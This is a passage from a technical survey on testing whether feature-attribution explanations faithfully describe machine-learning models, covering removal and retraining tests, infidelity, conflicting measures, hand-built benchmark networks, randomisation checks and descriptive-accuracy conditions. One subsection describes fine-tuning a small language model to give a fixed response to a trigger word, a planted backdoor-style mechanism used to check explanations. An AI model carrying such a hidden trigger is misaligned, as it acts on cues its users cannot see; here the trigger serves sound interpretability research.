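Suppose a model outputs 0.9 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present and 0.1 otherwise, and an input contains both features plus an irrelevant feature 3. Removing feature 1 leaves the output at 0.9 because feature 2 is still there, and removing feature 3 also leaves it unchanged. At $k=1$, therefore, an explanation that ranks feature 1 first gets the same removal score as one that ranks feature 3 first, even though the model uses feature 1 and not feature 3.

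The full curve helps, but only partly.

| Ranking | Removal scores, $k$ = 0 to 3 | Removal area (lower is better) | Keep-only area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The removal area distinguishes the accurate ranking from the other two but gives those two the same score, even though one of them puts the irrelevant feature first. The keep-only area distinguishes those two but gives the first and second rankings the same score. Using both tests puts all three in the right order.

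A flat curve followed by a sudden drop is a sign of redundancy. The tester can check for this by removing features in groups, but the 41 features of the NSL-KDD traffic data form 820 pairs and 10,660 triples. Grouping only the correlated features takes fewer tests, but then the tester can't tell which feature in a group the model uses.

Redundancy in the data can have a similar effect. Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, trained a logistic regression to recognise diabetes from 21 features in 24,000 health records. SHAP ranked general health first. Removing it lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.7318 to 0.7221. On simulated data, the score didn't change until the third removal. In a model of wine quality, removing alcohol lowered the share of variation explained from 0.292 to 0.264,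 and removing density as well lowered it to 0.145. Salih attributes these results to other features holding much of the same information as the one removed.

These results don't show that SHAP was wrong, or that the original diabetes model made little use of general health. Salih retrained the model after every removal, so the new model could shift weight to the remaining features. He also used the same data for training and testing. A more direct check would have been to keep the original model and replace every general health value with the average.

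Salih proposes an expected range of $A \pm pA$ for the accuracy after the top feature is removed, where $A$ is the original accuracy and $p$ is that feature's share of the total SHAP score. For general health, the share is about 19 per cent and the range is 0.59 to 0.87, so testers should not expect accuracy to collapse. But the range always contains the original accuracy, so an explanation that ranks a useless feature first would pass.

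### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues call their procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. They then train a network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better they rate the explanation. They train five networks for each setting and compare the results with those from a random ranking and a simple edge-detection filter, neither of which uses the model.

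The main argument for ROAR is that the new network has been trained on damaged images, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains a fall in accuracy. It could also learn during training that the average colour carries no information.

On all three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random at every percentage. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine attributions from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. Squaring the attributions before ranking them moved the three basic methods from below random to slightly above it. Squaring puts strong evidence *against* the predicted class near the top of the ranking. A tester who doesn't say how the ranking treats negative values therefore omits a detail that can reverse the result.

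The main objection is that the test uses a different model from the one the attributions describe, as in the intrusion-detection study that apparently retrained its networks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset, and removal without retraining as a measure of a particular model.

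ROAR can score a false explanation above a truthful one. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with images of two random black or white pixels, where the label is the colour of the first. To adapt their example slightly, suppose a badly trained model uses only the second pixel. A truthful explanation names that pixel. ROAR removes it and trains a new network, which learns to use the first pixel and reaches perfect accuracy. Because ROAR scores an explanation by how far accuracy falls, the truthful explanation gets the worst possible score. A method that always names the first pixel, whatever the model uses, gets the best possible score.

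An artificial test that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining also has a problem. Only four of the 16 features in their data contain any signal about the label, and they rank the other 12 first, the worst possible ranking. Accuracy falls quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stays level until all 12 are gone.

But all 16 features also share a source of noise, so the 12 are useful for subtracting that noise from the other four. For example, if feature 1 is signal plus noise and feature 2 is the noise alone, the best model computes feature 1 minus feature 2. It depends heavily on feature 2, even though feature 2 is unrelated to the label. Likewise, a linear model fitted by least squares to the 16-feature data will generally give weight to the 12 features. At least part of the early fall without retraining therefore correctly showed that the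 model relied on those features, and ROAR hid this.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since the study needed 540 modified image datasets. It suits a scientist who wants to know which features contain information about the world, but testing a particular model without retraining it is a better way to find out what that model does.

### Size, sign and interactions

Because a removal curve depends only on the order of the features, it misses wrong signs as well as exaggerated sizes.

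*Infidelity*, a measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes the numbers into account. The tester changes the input by some amount $I$, uses the attribution $\phi$ to predict how far the output will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

The average is over many changes, and lower is better. A looser alternative, *faithfulness correlation*, removes random sets of features of a fixed size and correlates the resulting falls in the model's output with the summed attributions of the removed features.

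The logistic model from the earlier worked example has weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Setting one feature at a time to zero lowers its total, before the conversion to a probability, by 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively.

| Attributions | Removal area | Infidelity | Correlation, one feature at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.417 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 300, 2, 1, 0 | 0.417 | 22,052 | 0.78 |
| 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0.417 | 4 | 1.00 |

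The bottom row wrongly presents feature 3 as evidence against the prediction. Infidelity detects this error, but the correlation doesn't, because subtracting the same amount from every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged.

Infidelity works only if the attributions and the output are in the same units. If the tester measured the output as a probability, the falls would be 0.251, 0.101, 0.029 and 0, and the correct weights would look badly wrong. A method that rescales its attributions for display would fail for the same reason.

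A check that takes less computation is to change the features with attributions near zero. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes this among its tests, and treats a large change in the prediction as a sign that the sizes of the attributions are unreliable, even if their order is right.

An attribution method can also be better at estimating the size of a feature's effect than its sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions for 116 internal features of a language model by altering each feature and observing the effect. In its linear setting, the correlation between SHAP's attributions and the effects was 0.256 for importance but −0.054 for direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear model did much better on direction, at 0.410. In that setting, SHAP would give some help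 in choosing which features to examine, but almost none in deciding whether to increase or decrease them.

Interactions between features are harder to handle. In the model that needs feature 1 or feature 2, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the score by 0.8. If the tester only removes single features, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is zero for both, which suggests that the model ignores them. If the tester gives equal weight to removing feature 1, feature 2 and the pair, the best attribution is about 0.27 each. It predicts a fall of 0.27 for removing either feature, when the actual fall is zero, and 0.53 for removing both, when the actual fall is 0.8. Its infidelity is 0.07, which is the lowest possible here because adding separate contributions can't represent a model in which either feature is enough.

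Infidelity therefore reveals that something is missing from the explanation, but the score depends on which changes the tester makes to the input. Sarpong and Commey note that adding small random noise tests something different from removing whole features. Large changes also bring back the problem of unnatural inputs.

### Tuning an explanation to the test

Anyone who knows the test can design an explanation to do well on it. For infidelity there is even a formula for the winning attribution, which Sarpong and Commey give as

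$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\left[II^\top\right]^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[I\left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right]$$

This is legitimate because $\phi^*$ is the best additive summary of the model's response to those changes. But its low infidelity is guaranteed, so it provides no independent evidence. The same is true when Madsen searches for the explanation with the best removal score. A fair comparison would need a different set of changes or a different measure.

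Tuning can also improve an explanation's score on a removal test without using the model. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps for images, either by averaging neighbouring pixels or by replacing each value with the highest one nearby. The blurring didn't use the image, the label or the network, so it couldn't add information about the network. They compared blurred with unblurred maps on three datasets, for nine kinds of map (including some baselines) and three removal percentages, which makes 81 comparisons for each kind of blur. Averaging improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and taking the highest value improved it in 74. With ROAD, a variant intended to correct faults in ROAR, the two blurs improved the score in 78 and 76 comparisons.

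The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid patches, while sharp maps remove scattered pixels that a network can fill in from their neighbours. Song and colleagues also compared two ways of removing half of each image at random from a set of bird photographs, without using the model. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when the missing pixels were scattered and 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle.

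This casts some doubt on the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which Hooker and colleagues observed seem to remove whole objects. They may have scored well because they found the right objects or because they removed compact patches, and a comparison with scattered random pixels can't show which. Random patches of similar size and shape would be a better baseline, but this takes more work because each method needs its own. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the score together with how patchy or smooth the maps are. Across the unblurred methods, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

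Their experiments all used images. Text and tables have no such obvious equivalent of blur, though other shortcuts may exist.

### Measures that disagree

Running several measures makes tuning harder, but they may disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same prediction. The proof uses one model with four features and an output of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

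| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

All the measurements were correct. Feature 1 matters most when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 on their own give an output of only 1, because their effect depends on the other two. In an additive model, the first explanation would have scored best on all three measures.

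The proof shows only that such conflicts are possible. *ICE* gives some idea of how common they are in language models, since its two criteria disagreed in 44 per cent of the cases. Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that one measure ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another.

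The right measure depends on what the explanation claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* discusses the notices in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. In its example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the first two factors 2 points, so a notice listing two reasons would include late payments and recent applications.

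A keep-only test favours that notice, because those two factors alone account for 5.5 points, more than any other pair. A removal test favours a notice that names the short history and the late payments, because correcting both lowers the score by 7. The removal test seems better for an applicant who wants to know what to fix. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the Shapley notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting that entry alone would lower the score by 4. Heavy credit use ties with short history in the removal test, so a tester should also report such ties.

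### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. For a removal score, readers need at least the following:

- the model and the exact output, such as a probability, a total before conversion or accuracy, and whether anyone retrained the model after removal
- what counts as one feature, and which features overlap heavily
- the replacement value, with results for at least one alternative
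- how the ranking treats negative attributions, and any blurring, rescaling or thresholding
- the values of $k$ and the way the area was calculated
- the score for random rankings, matched in shape if the features are pixels
- the number of samples and repeated runs, and the spread of scores, including any differences between groups of people
- the result of at least one other measure, even if it disagrees
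- whether anyone used the same measure to design or select the explanation

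## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

When two measures of faithfulness disagree about an ordinary model, nobody has the correct explanation to check them against. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing the data, the model or both so that they know beforehand what a correct explanation would contain.

### Simulation studies

Murdoch and colleagues suggest simulation studies in which the researcher generates data from a simple rule and trains a model until it makes almost no mistakes on new examples. An accurate explanation should then recover the rule. They cite studies in which researchers built particular interactions between features into the data and checked whether their method found them.

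Murdoch and colleagues claim only that a model with such accurate predictions has probably learned "some aspects" of the process that generated the data. They are right to be cautious, because a model can predict perfectly without following the rule.

Suppose the rule is that a patient is ill if they have a fever. In the simulated data, everyone with a fever also has a fast heartbeat and nobody else does, so a model can predict illness perfectly from either feature.

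| Model | What it computes | Accurate attributions for an ill patient (fever, heartbeat) | Result of the simulation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fever | 1, 0 | Correct |
| B | Heartbeat | 0, 1 | Wrong |
| C | Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | Partly wrong |

All three attributions accurately describe their models, but the study scores them against the rule, so two of them lose marks. A useless method that always credits fever would get full marks on all three models.

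The researcher can prevent this by generating the features independently. Some patients then have a fever without a fast heartbeat, and models B and C no longer predict perfectly. If the data contain every combination of features and the model gets them all right, its behaviour must match the rule. Its inner workings may still differ from the rule, like those of the loan model that added a number for the postcode and later subtracted it. Covering every combination is only possible for small problems, since 50 yes-or-no features have more than a quadrillion combinations.

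A model that makes some mistakes causes a similar problem. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) discusses OpenXAI, an earlier benchmark with simulated data. OpenXAI's correct attributions hold for the most accurate possible model, but they are not guaranteed to hold for the imperfect model that training produces.

### Networks with a known mechanism

For their own benchmark, Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so they know exactly what each one computes. Each network does one simple kind of reasoning, much as a unit test checks one small piece of a program.

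The simplest networks add up weighted features. In others, one feature can cancel another's effect, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has taken a fever drug. Some networks contain interactions, in which a yes-or-no feature changes another feature's weight. Some depend on a feature being zero, such as heart rate in a model of heart disease. Others compute a logical AND or OR.

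Lee and colleagues ran seven attribution methods on 1,000 test records for each type of network and repeated this five times. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, so lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling | Interactions | Meaningful zero | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
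| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME (lasso) | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |

Integrated gradients, which also did well in the security studies, has no measurable error on five of the six tests but fails on the one with cancelling features. For example, suppose a network computes $\max(0, a - 10b)$ for an input with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. Feature $b$ cancels feature $a$, and the output is 0. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), $a - 10b$ never rises above zero, so the output stays at 0 and integrated gradients assigns zero to both features. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the orders in which the features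 can be added. If $a$ is added first, it raises the output by 2 and $b$ then lowers it by 2. If $b$ is added first, neither feature changes the output. The averages are +1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, which at least show that the features have opposing effects.

Lee and colleagues blame the gradient methods' errors on the same kind of vanishing response. But when they trained ordinary networks on the same data, the error of integrated gradients on cancelling features fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They suspect that training spreads the conflict over several neurons, so the response doesn't vanish completely. A hand-built network can therefore make a method look worse than it would be in practice.

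For interactions, the comparison was reversed, with integrated gradients having an error of 0.000 on the hand-built networks and 0.084 on the trained ones. In a simulation study, researchers would have seen only the 0.084 and attributed it to the method, although some of it probably comes from the networks' imperfect learning.

KernelSHAP's errors are puzzling because it estimates the same quantity as Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to its use of a linear model to describe non-linear networks. But with enough altered copies of the input, KernelSHAP should arrive at the Shapley values even for a non-linear network, so using too few copies may have caused many of the errors.

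Knowing the mechanism also doesn't always settle the correct attribution. Lee and colleagues derive their correct attributions by setting features to a reference value, usually zero. Suppose a credit model gives salary a larger weight for older applicants. It would be defensible to credit the whole effect to salary or to give part of it to age. The 0.073 for Shapley value sampling on interactions may partly reflect a different way of sharing credit.

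The benchmark also revealed a programming error in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods. In another type of network, some features add the same amount to every class's score and so can't affect the prediction. DeepLIFT should ignore them, but its average error was 62.9, while the other six methods had none. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied one of DeepLIFT's steps in the wrong circumstances, and their corrected version had no error. On an ordinary model, where the right explanation isn't known, the mistake would have looked like another disagreement between methods.

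### Planted triggers and shortcuts

Researchers can train a known mechanism into a large language model, even though they can't set its weights by hand. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which responds to the trigger more reliably. An ideal explanation attributes the response entirely to the trigger word and scores 1.

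| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Integrated gradients ranks last here, which is a good reason not to assume that a method will perform equally well on different kinds of model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the straight line it follows from a baseline to the input is unsuitable for text, because there is nothing halfway between two words.

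The perfect score for removing single tokens is less impressive than it looks, because removing one word is enough to stop the planted response. If a prompt contained the trigger twice, removing either copy would probably change nothing. The low scores for the ordinary version could mean either that all the methods failed or that the fine-tuning didn't plant a clean mechanism.

The image tests have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one dataset every combination was equally common, and in the other certain objects tended to appear on certain backgrounds, so a network could use the background as a shortcut. For a convolutional network, integrated gradients put 95 per cent of the attribution on the object without the shortcut and 53 per cent with it. A faithful explanation should show such a drop if the network learned the shortcut.

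For a vision transformer, another type of image network, the figures were 68 and 49 per cent. Lee and colleagues think this network may have attended to the background even without the shortcut, but integrated gradients may also have misrepresented the network. Moving the objects to different backgrounds and checking whether the predictions change would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Networks compiled from programs

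A more elaborate way to get a known mechanism is to start from a computer program. The tool Tracr converts a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. One such program reads a sequence and tracks what fraction of it so far is the letter x. Tracr's networks have unnatural weights, so the benchmark InterpBench retrains them to resemble ordinary networks while keeping each step of the program in the same component.

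In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these networks to test explanations written by language models. They labelled each of 163 components with one of five roles and a short description, both taken from the original program. Each language model could run experiments on a network before explaining its components.

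| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Because 72 of the components have the same role, a language model that always gave that answer would be right 44 per cent of the time. The descriptions scored lower than the roles, so the language models often had the right general idea about a component but got the details wrong. Two of the four models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the descriptions. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two grades, partly because language models can favour their own answers. On a small sample, these grades agreed substantially with those of human judges.

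Khan and colleagues left out two networks that perform a much-studied task, in case the language models remembered the published answer. Anyone who tests a language model's explanations against a known mechanism has to consider this risk.

Researchers can't score explanations of ordinary networks this way. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that even the best possible score is hard to determine for a realistic network, so they also trained a model with known internal connections and measured how well methods recover them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) calls benchmarks of this type the clearest established source of ground truth for locating the parts of a network that perform a task.

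### Randomising the model

Researchers who don't know a model's mechanism can still destroy it and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced this control for saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that mattered to a network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the maps as they went. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that describes its learning should change.

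Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, both changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on its way back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no neural network.

Integrated gradients is harder to judge. After randomising several layers of the network, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in the method's maps, but the signs of the attributions were unrelated to the original signs. The method multiplies the network's response by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are.

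Suppose a linear model is given an image of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. Trained weights of 3, −1, 2 and −1 give attributions of 0, 0, 2 and −1. Random weights of −2, 1, −1 and 2 give attributions of 0, 0, −1 and 2. The rank correlation between the two sets of attributions is −1 with the signs and 0.78 without them, so a heat map of absolute values would make the two models look alike.

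In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were over 95 per cent accurate on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as supporting the prediction, and someone who looked only at its maps might have accepted them.

A method whose output never changes can't help debug a model, but whether a method fails the test depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained some networks to recognise one and some the other. Guided backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, the maps for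 a trained network and a random one may both follow the object's outline, so their similarity is weaker evidence against the method than it seems.

Passing the test shows that the explanation depends on the learned weights, but not that it is right. Gradients with every sign reversed would present evidence for the prediction as evidence against it, and they would pass as easily as the correct gradients.

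### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, got a similar result from BERT, a well-known language model. They gave it random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in its internal values correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values, could also predict this to some extent. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so the probe was presumably learning from the words themselves.

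To guard against such findings, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is the result for the trained network (such as the probe's accuracy) and $T_b$ is the result for copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

One test compared a trained BERT model with 20 copies that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but at no layer did their results differ significantly from those of probes on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies.

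The negative results are weak evidence that the other layers had learned nothing. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If a single copy matches the trained model, the p-value rises to 0.095, so a layer must outperform all 20 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. For sentiment, the trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a test with more copies might have detected it.

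The result also depends on what the tester randomises. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues looked for the locations of places in another language model, Pythia-160m. They kept its learned word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The trained model's final layers did better than those of the partly randomised copies, which suggests that the trained layers add information beyond the word representations. Randomising everything would have tested whether the model had learned anything about location.

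Méloux and colleagues call correcting such errors "a very low bar". Several incompatible explanations of the same model can all beat a random one. If either of two features is enough for a high score, "the model uses the first" and "the model uses the second" might both pass. A probe can also succeed by finding information that the network contains but never uses.

### Trueness and precision

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, split descriptive accuracy into trueness and precision, following an international standard for measurement. *Trueness* is the probability of getting the correct ranking of the features. *Precision*, which they also call stability, is how similar the rankings are when the data change slightly. An explanation method that gives the same wrong ranking every time is precise but not true.

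They tested eight combinations of model and explanation method on 25 datasets. For each one, they resampled the training data 200 times, trained a new model each time, and compared the resulting rankings. They also used smaller and smaller training sets to see what happened as the models became less accurate.

To measure precision, they counted the swaps of neighbouring features needed to turn one ranking into another, then divided by the number of pairs of features. Turning A, B, C into B, A, C takes one swap, and three features form three pairs, so the distance is 1/3. They gave more weight to the top places and rescaled the result so that 1 means identical rankings. Precision and their measure of trueness both improved as the models became more accurate. For rankings of whole models, SHAP applied to XGBoost did best when model accuracy was low, and the coefficients of a logistic regression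 did best when it was high.

However, Liu and Udell couldn't measure trueness, because they didn't know the correct rankings. They used an upper limit instead. If $r$ is the ranking from one run, $r^*$ the correct ranking and $r_{\text{mode}}$ the most frequent one, then

$$P(r = r^*) \le P(r = r_{\text{mode}})$$

A method can't be right more often than it gives its most frequent answer. The experiment used this upper limit as its score, counting how often a method gave its most frequent ranking of the top three features. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C. A method that finds it in 60 runs out of 100 scores 0.6, while a method that gives C, B, A every time scores 1. The score is therefore a second measure of repeatability, and the experiment provides little evidence about trueness.

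### Stability and its limits

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) also measured repeatability because they had no correct explanations to compare with. They studied explanations of whole models on 25 datasets, repeating each analysis 100 times with different training data. One of their measures, average overlap, takes the fraction of features that two ranked lists share in their top one, top two and so on up to their top $k$, then averages these fractions. If one list is A, B, C and the other is B, A, C, the fractions are 0, 1 and 1, so the average overlap is 0.67.

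The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. On one genetic dataset, shuffling a random forest's features produced rankings with an overlap above 0.9, while every other method stayed below 0.3. No method was always the most stable, and simple models weren't always more stable than complex ones. Different methods often disagreed on the same data.

Gan and colleagues also found no general link between a model's accuracy and the stability of its explanation, which seems to contradict Liu and Udell. The difference may arise because Liu and Udell lowered accuracy by training models on very small samples. Such models probably differ more from one another, so their rankings would also vary more.

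Both studies trained a new model for every repeat. If one model uses fever and the next uses heartbeat, accurate explanations of them should differ, so instability across retrained models doesn't show that the explanation method is at fault. The instability matters more to a scientist who wants to draw conclusions about the world from the ranking. To test the method alone, the researcher has to keep one model fixed and rerun the explanation, as Warnecke and colleagues did with their malware detectors.

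Gan and colleagues treat stability as necessary for reliability but not sufficient. In one of their tasks, which involved sorting records into groups, every method had an accuracy of zero on a breast cancer dataset, but the groups were still moderately consistent from one repeat to the next.

For a patient with a heart rate of zero, gradient times input multiplies the network's gradient by zero, so it assigns the heart rate no contribution. It does this on every run and for every network, even if the network predicted death because the heart had stopped. Integrated gradients makes the same mistake if its baseline for heart rate is also zero. In tests by Lee and colleagues, gradient times input had an error of 3.287 on the OR networks, with a standard deviation of only 0.005 over the five trials.

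## Checking each stated reason against the model

A medical system predicts that a patient is at high risk of a disease and gives a high blood test value as a reason. The patient changes their habits to lower the value, then learns that the prediction would have been the same if the value had been low. Albini and colleagues use this example to show that a false reason can damage trust in a system even when its diagnosis is right. If the patient never discovers the mistake, they keep trusting a system that gave them a false reason.

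The removal score can miss such a mistake, because the removal curve still falls steeply if an explanation ranks the other features correctly and puts the blood value near the bottom. The researchers therefore replace the score with conditions that every stated reason must meet. They first proposed these conditions in *Descriptive accuracy in explanations* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2022), and their 2023 paper added a user study and new variants of LIME and SHAP.

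The conditions draw on argumentation theory. In Toulmin's account of argument, a claim rests on data, and a warrant connects the two. Here the prediction is the claim and the stated features are the data, so the explanation is accurate only if something in the model connects them. The researchers also borrow the idea that a reason can support a claim or count against it.

### The three conditions

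The definitions cover *probabilistic classifiers*, which take features that each have a fixed list of possible values and give each possible label a probability. Let $x$ be the input, $\omega$ the label the classifier predicts, and $P(\omega \mid x)$ the probability of that label. Let $x^{(i)}$ be any input that differs from $x$ only in feature $i$.

*Naive descriptive accuracy* is for explanations that list a set $F$ of relevant features:

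$$\text{for every } i \in F, \text{ there is an } x^{(i)} \text{ with } P(\omega \mid x^{(i)}) \neq P(\omega \mid x)$$

Each listed feature must have at least one other value that would change the probability if the rest of the input stayed the same.

*Dialectical descriptive accuracy* is for explanations that separate supporting features $F_+$ from opposing features $F_-$:

$$\begin{aligned} i \in F_+ &\Rightarrow P(\omega \mid x) > P(\omega \mid x^{(i)}) \text{ for every } x^{(i)} \\ i \in F_- &\Rightarrow P(\omega \mid x) < P(\omega \mid x^{(i)}) \text{ for every } x^{(i)} \end{aligned}$$

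Changing a supporting feature to any other value must lower the probability, and changing an opposing feature to any other value must raise it. An explanation that meets this condition also meets the naive one. Both conditions apply to any probabilistic classifier.

*Structural descriptive accuracy* needs a classifier with a known structure, written as a set $SD$ of direct links between variables. If $R$ is the set of links that the explanation states, then

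$$R \subseteq SD$$

The explanation may state only links that exist in the model. This condition applies to Bayesian network classifiers, which represent the dependencies between variables as a graph, and to chain classifiers, which use the output of one classifier as an input to the next. The naive and dialectical conditions also apply to individual links in these models. The tester changes the value of the variable at the start of a link and checks the probability of the variable at its end.

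*Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) shows why intermediate variables matter, using the example of a classifier that decides whether to play outside. The classifier predicts rain from the temperature and air pressure, then combines that prediction with the wind and temperature. An explanation that mentions only wind, temperature and pressure omits the rain prediction, so it could be the same for a neural network that never predicts rain.

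Only the structural condition always requires knowledge of a model's inner workings, although Albini and colleagues tie descriptive accuracy to them. Anyone who can query a classifier can check the other two conditions for a list of input features.

None of the conditions sets a minimum size for a feature's effect. If the patient's risk is 0.90 with a high blood value and 0.89 with a low one, an explanation can cite the high value as support and satisfy both the naive and the dialectical condition, even though the system would still predict a high risk if the patient lowered the value. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that the naive condition allows changes in probability that don't change the classification. To rule out such explanations, a tester would have to require a minimum effect or a change in the predicted label.

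### An example with an intermediate variable

Albini and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a small financial classifier. It first uses currency devaluation, the housing market and the news to predict whether consumer confidence will drop. It then uses that prediction and the company's share price trend to predict whether a problematic external event will occur. Each variable is either plus or minus.

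When all four features are plus, the classifier predicts both a drop in confidence and an external event. The table gives the probability of each outcome after a change to one feature, along with SHAP's attributions for the external event.

| Feature changed to minus | Probability of a drop in confidence | Probability of an external event | SHAP attribution for the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | |
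| Share price trend | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Currency devaluation | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| Healthy housing market | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Negative news | 0.35 | 0.00 | +0.25 |

SHAP counts the devaluation as support for the external event, but changing the devaluation alone does not change the event's probability. This violates the naive condition, as does the housing market's SHAP value of −0.05, for the same reason. (The paper's text gives the event's probability as 1 and its table gives 0.60, but the argument holds for either number.)

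SHAP's two small attributions come from the classifier's behaviour on other inputs. When the housing market is unhealthy and the news isn't negative, the devaluation decides whether the classifier predicts a drop in confidence, which affects the external event. SHAP includes such cases in its average. If it computed the Shapley values exactly, it would give zero to a feature that had no effect on any input.

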